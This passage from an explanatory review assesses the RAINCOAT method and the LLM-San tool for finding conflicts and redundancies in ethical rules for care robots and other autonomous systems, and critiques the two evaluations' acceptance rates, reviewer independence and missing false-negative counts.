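Even with this purpose, the checker would miss the fault in the original rule unless someone also stated that an unresponsive person does not assent. Otherwise, the solver could satisfy the purpose with a case in which a person is unresponsive but assents. Once a person had thought of the missing term and added it, RAINCOAT would send the stakeholders back to Stage II, where LLM-San might suggest this link between the two measures.

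Stakeholders have needed new terms for other repairs too. The Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* page lists an event called `AskCallHelp` that they added to resolve a situational conflict.

The rule about falls also conflicts with a rule that requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the alarm sounds at minute 1. The robot must call by minute 3, but the rule about falls forbids calling until minute 4. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time for the call.

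This repair has a drawback similar to that of the delayed battery warning. After one minute, no rule prevents the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes, even if there is no fire. An extra defeater for smoke would not solve the problem in LEGOS-SLEEC, which evaluates defeaters at the moment of the fall, before the alarm sounds. In describing how to build the robot, Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the need for assent. That priority is probably closer to what stakeholders want, but the repaired rules do not include it.

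### Checking the robot as well as the rules

A robot may fail to follow its rules even when the rules are sound. In the fourth stage of the 2026 process, engineers connect the terms in the rules to the robot's sensors, conversations and actions. They train it on examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour and add guardrails, which monitor its decisions while it runs and block actions that would break a rule.

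In the fifth stage, a tool checks a formal model of the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. In their example, a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and another two to establish that the person assents, so it calls for help after five minutes, but the rule allows only four. The engineers have to change the design so that a less important task cannot delay the response to a fall.

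## What the tests showed and what they left out

Feng and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, reviewers judged LLM-San's suggestions for nine existing rule sets. In the second, two pairs of stakeholders wrote new rules for two systems, with and without RAINCOAT.

### Nine systems and 103 suggestions

The first test used the 233 rules from the group's earlier ICSE study. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the relations that LLM-San suggested for these rules. Two to four of them reviewed each system, according to an anonymised manuscript of the paper. They worked separately, marked each relation correct or incorrect in an online form, and timed themselves. A relation counted as correct if a majority accepted it. Feng and colleagues then reran the checker with the accepted relations and asked the reviewers whether each new issue was relevant.

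LLM-San suggested 103 relations after filtering, and the reviewers accepted 53 of them (51%).

| System | Rules | Events / measures | Accepted | Rejected | New issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (home-care robot) | 39 | 41 / 15 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| ASPEN (forest protection) | 15 | 25 / 18 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| AutoCar (priority for emergency vehicles) | 19 | 36 / 26 | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| BSN (health monitoring) | 29 | 33 / 31 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
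| CSI-Cobot (industrial robot arms) | 20 | 23 / 11 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DAISY (hospital triage) | 26 | 45 / 31 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| DPA (data-protection compliance) | 26 | 28 / 25 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DressAssist (dressing robot) | 31 | 54 / 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD (driver attention) | 28 | 29 / 20 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The acceptance rate ranged from 75% for DAISY and 70% for ASPEN down to 24% for AutoCar and 11% for SafeSCAD. DAISY and ASPEN account for 34 of the 53 accepted relations. For the other six systems that received suggestions, the reviewers accepted 19 of 56 (34%), so a team with a new system has little reason to expect a rate near 51%.

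LLM-San suggested no relations for DressAssist, even though DressAssist has more terms than any other system, enough for 2,292 pairs of events or pairs of measures. At least some of those pairs are probably related. The model may have returned no relations, or the filter may have removed them all. The results do not show which, because they include only the relations that passed the filter.

Reviewing a system's relations took between 4 and 30 minutes. The shortest review covered four relations for BSN and the longest covered five for DPA, so the difficulty of the relations seems to have mattered more than their number.

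Of the 53 accepted relations, 27 were contradictions between events and 13 were mutually exclusive measures. The rest were five implications, five `forbids` relations, two equalities and one `happensBefore`. If people rather than the model added all five `forbids` relations, as the paper's description of LLM-San implies, the model's score falls to 48 of 98, or 49%. Three of the five belong to DAISY, so some of the new issues there might not be due to LLM-San either.

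The table of DAISY's results lists no equality among the 15 accepted relations, although the paper gives `MeetingUser equal MeetingPatient` as one of them. The example may come from a different run.

### Thirteen new issues

With the accepted relations, the checker found six vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies that it had missed before. DAISY had five of the conflicts and four of the redundancies, ASPEN had one of each, and BSN had two redundancies. The reviewers judged all 13 issues relevant.

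These issues are the best evidence for the method, because both the manual review and the ICSE study had missed them. They also took little work to find. Even if four reviewers had spent 30 minutes on each of the eight systems with suggestions, the reviewing would have taken 16 person-hours.

But the 13 issues may not be 13 separate faults, because the checker counts vacuous conflicts by rule and would count the one clash in the battery example as two. Some of the conflicts may also come from missing deadlines, as in that example, rather than from incompatible norms.

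Reported redundancies need even more care. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a care robot has the rule `when GiveSedative then not GiveStimulant`, and reviewers accept `GiveSedative isContradictoryWith GiveStimulant`. No allowed trace can then contain both events at once, so the checker reports the rule as redundant. But the robot may be physically able to give both drugs, and the rule may be all that stops it. If a stakeholder deletes the rule, the ban is gone. The reviewers have mistaken a prohibition for an impossibility, which is easy to do when their job is to think about what must not happen.

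Something similar may have happened with BSN. Its only accepted relation was a contradiction between two events, and adding it produced two redundancies. Two rules that each forbid one event when the other occurs would give this result, though other rules could too.

The test found no new cases of insufficiency, and it could not have found any, because an extra relation can only remove allowed traces. Relations can clear up false alarms about insufficiency, which was one of Feng and colleagues' reasons for adding them, but they do not report whether any of the 38 cases from the ICSE study disappeared.

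### Reviewers who were also authors

All the stakeholders in both tests were co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this as a threat to validity, but say they divided the authors into those who developed the method and those who evaluated it, and kept the two groups completely separate throughout the project.

This separation reduces the risk that reviewers were defending their own design, but a co-author still has an interest in the result. The separation may also have been incomplete. A philosopher, described in the paper as a non-technical stakeholder, helped choose the names of the relations, and a philosopher also took part in the evaluation. If this was the same person, at least one reviewer had helped with the design.

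The reviewers rejected nearly half of the suggestions, so they were not approving everything. Their verdict on the 13 issues is weaker evidence, because the issues follow logically from the rules and the relations the reviewers had already accepted. A reviewer who had agreed that two events can never happen together would find it hard to dismiss a conflict between rules that require both at once. Showing only the rules and the reported issues to outside reviewers would have been a better test.

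The majority rule also set a different standard for different systems, because a relation needed approval from both reviewers when there were two, but from only two of the three when there were three. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, so some of the 50 rejected relations may have been accepted by one reviewer.

### Two pairs of stakeholders and two systems

The second test covered the whole RAINCOAT process. Two pairs, a philosopher with a psychologist and a lawyer with a medical doctor, each wrote rules for two systems, Tabiat and Casper. Tabiat is a smartphone app with sensors that records the symptoms of people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and keeps their doctors informed. Casper is a robot that helps people with dementia do everyday activities at home.

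The pairs worked under three conditions. In the unguided condition, they wrote rules however they liked and checked them by hand. In the guided condition, they followed Stage I of RAINCOAT, which matches principles with the system's capabilities, but still checked the rules by hand. In the third condition, they used all of RAINCOAT, including the automated checks. Afterwards, Feng and colleagues ran LLM-San and the checker on the rules from the first two conditions, and the stakeholders reviewed the relations.

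| System | Way of working | Pair | Rules | Relations accepted / rejected | Vacuous conflicts | Situational conflicts | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabiat | unguided | philosopher, psychologist | 19 | 13 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabiat | full RAINCOAT | lawyer, doctor | 28 | 17 / 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Casper | guided, checked by hand | lawyer, doctor | 57 | 11 / 18 | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| Casper | full RAINCOAT | philosopher, psychologist | 26 | 23 / 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

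The assignment of pairs follows the paper's list of experiments, which conflicts with the sentence that introduces it. According to that sentence, the philosopher and psychologist used RAINCOAT for Tabiat, and the other pair had no tool support.

Across the four rule sets, the stakeholders accepted 64 of 145 suggested relations, or 44%. That share is lower than in the first test, and only the last set reached 51%.

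The most striking result is for Casper, where the rules that the lawyer and the doctor had checked by hand still contained 36 issues, while the rules written with RAINCOAT contained none. (The total in the paper's text is 34, but the 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies it lists add up to 36.) Feng and colleagues conclude that automated checking was essential to prevent an inconsistent rule set.

The 36 issues show that two careful people can miss a great deal in 57 rules. But the absence of issues in the RAINCOAT sets shows little more than that both pairs finished the process, which ends only when the checker finds nothing that needs fixing.

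The number of repair rounds also casts doubt on the checker's role in the Casper result. With RAINCOAT, the philosopher and the psychologist needed one repair round for insufficiency, one for redundancy and none for conflicts. If this means that the first check found no conflicts, the difference from the other pair's 24 conflicts would come from how the two pairs wrote their rules, not from the checker.

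One difference is the number of rules. A set of 57 rules contains 1,596 pairs that could conflict, while a set of 26 contains only 325. If conflicts grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a set of 26 rules would have about five conflicts instead of 24, whoever wrote it. This estimate is rough because some conflicts involve more than two rules, but it shows how much of the difference could come from size alone.

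For Tabiat, the checker found problems in the lawyer and doctor's rules, which needed one round of repairs for vacuous conflicts, three for situational conflicts and three for insufficiency. The repaired rules had no conflicts or redundancies, but neither did the other pair's unguided rules, so RAINCOAT did not visibly improve consistency.

### People or method?

RAINCOAT may have improved coverage for Tabiat. With it, the lawyer and the doctor wrote 28 rules using 37 events and 18 measures, while the unguided pair wrote 19 rules using 27 events and 13 measures. Feng and colleagues explain that the unguided pair applied the principles to only some of the system's main capabilities and did not work through every combination. This is plausible, since Stage I is meant to make people work through those combinations.

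However, the lawyer and the doctor also wrote more rules than the philosopher and the psychologist for Casper (57 compared with 26), where both pairs had the Stage I guidance. They may write more rules whatever the method. The design cannot separate the two explanations, because any comparison of the methods also compares either different people or different systems.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs had different expertise, but say they looked only at whether the whole set of rules was well-formed and did not compare rules specific to a profession. However, a lawyer and a psychologist may differ in how many conflicts they create as well as in which norms they think of. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that two systems are few, but say they chose two real and very different ones. That makes the test more varied, though each combination of system and method still has only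 one pair.

Practice may also have affected the results. After using RAINCOAT, the stakeholders who had checked the Casper rules by hand said they regretted not having looked for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness in those rules. This suggests that they did the manual task first and had more experience by the time they used RAINCOAT. They also said that these checks made them more confident that they had written enough rules. That confidence helps people who have to decide when to stop, but it doesn't show that the rules are complete.

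RAINCOAT took at least twice as long as the guided condition and produced about half as many rules, so each finished rule took more than four times as long. The comparison is unfair to RAINCOAT in one respect, because the faster pair left 36 issues in its rules and nobody measured how long it would have taken to repair them. In the anonymised manuscript, one aim of the test was to find out whether RAINCOAT leads to faster convergence. The version with the authors' names replaces this aim with finding out how well RAINCOAT supports stakeholders. The test could not have shown whether RAINCOAT converges faster, because the conditions with manual checks had no repair rounds to compare.

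### Missing measurements

The largest gap is that Feng and colleagues did not count false negatives, the true relations that LLM-San failed to suggest. The captions of both results tables label the rejected relations "false negative (FP)", but these are false positives, suggestions that reviewers rejected. An acceptance rate of 51% is compatible with LLM-San having found nearly all of the true relations or only a small fraction of them.

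The number of missed relations matters because each one can hide a conflict. To count them, someone would have to list the true relations by hand before seeing the model's suggestions. *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (2026) did this for pairs of software requirements in which one requires the other. The study had a list of 65 such pairs and grouped the requirements by topic so that the model could focus on one group at a time. Of the 29 pairs that fell within a group, ChatGPT 4.5 and ChatGPT 4o each found seven. The models could not find the other 36 because the prompts never presented the two requirements together. These figures do not apply to LLM-San, which compares short names and looks for different relations. But they show that a model can miss most of the relations it is asked to find, and that an acceptance rate would not reveal this.

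Making a list by hand would also test the claim that reviewing ChatGPT's suggestions is faster than finding the relations manually. Feng and colleagues make this claim when they address the risk that ChatGPT misinterprets terms, which they say is handled by having stakeholders review every suggestion. They timed the reviews but not the manual alternative. The claim is probably true for a complete search through DAISY's 1,455 pairs, but less obviously so for a stakeholder who reads the 26 rules and writes down the few relations that seem to matter.

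The results also do not show how much the filter contributes. Feng and colleagues do not report how many relations the model proposed before filtering, how many true ones the filter removed, or how the reviewers would have judged an unfiltered list. They also give only one set of suggestions for each system, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. However, they developed the prompt on separate small examples, so they did not tune it to the nine systems in the test.

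### No rerun with a newer model

The paper identifies the model only as GPT-4.0 or ChatGPT. OpenAI has offered several models under those names, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone which one produced the 103 suggestions.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either test or a rerun with a 2025 or 2026 model. Calinescu and colleagues report no new test of LLM-San in the group's March 2026 overview, and Kleijwegt and colleagues tested explanations and repairs instead in their SLEEC-LLM study. The 51% comes from one unspecified model from 2024 or earlier, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models.

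A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about doors, cameras and batteries, but it may not do better where the answer depends on details of the system that LLM-San's prompt leaves out. It might also suggest many more relations, which would reduce the number of misses but give the reviewers more work.

Results from other tasks cannot fill the gap. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested models on five requirements tasks. They used GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 for two of these, which were to find links between project documents and to explain them. Performance depended strongly on the task, and no model was consistently the best.

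Dąbrowski and colleagues also note that few researchers in the field publish the materials needed to repeat their studies. Feng and colleagues published their program and test materials, so a rerun should be fairly easy. It could use the same nine lists of terms, and reviewers would need to vote only on relations that the 2024 reviewers had not already judged. If outside reviewers first listed the relations they could find by hand, the rerun could also measure how many the model misses.
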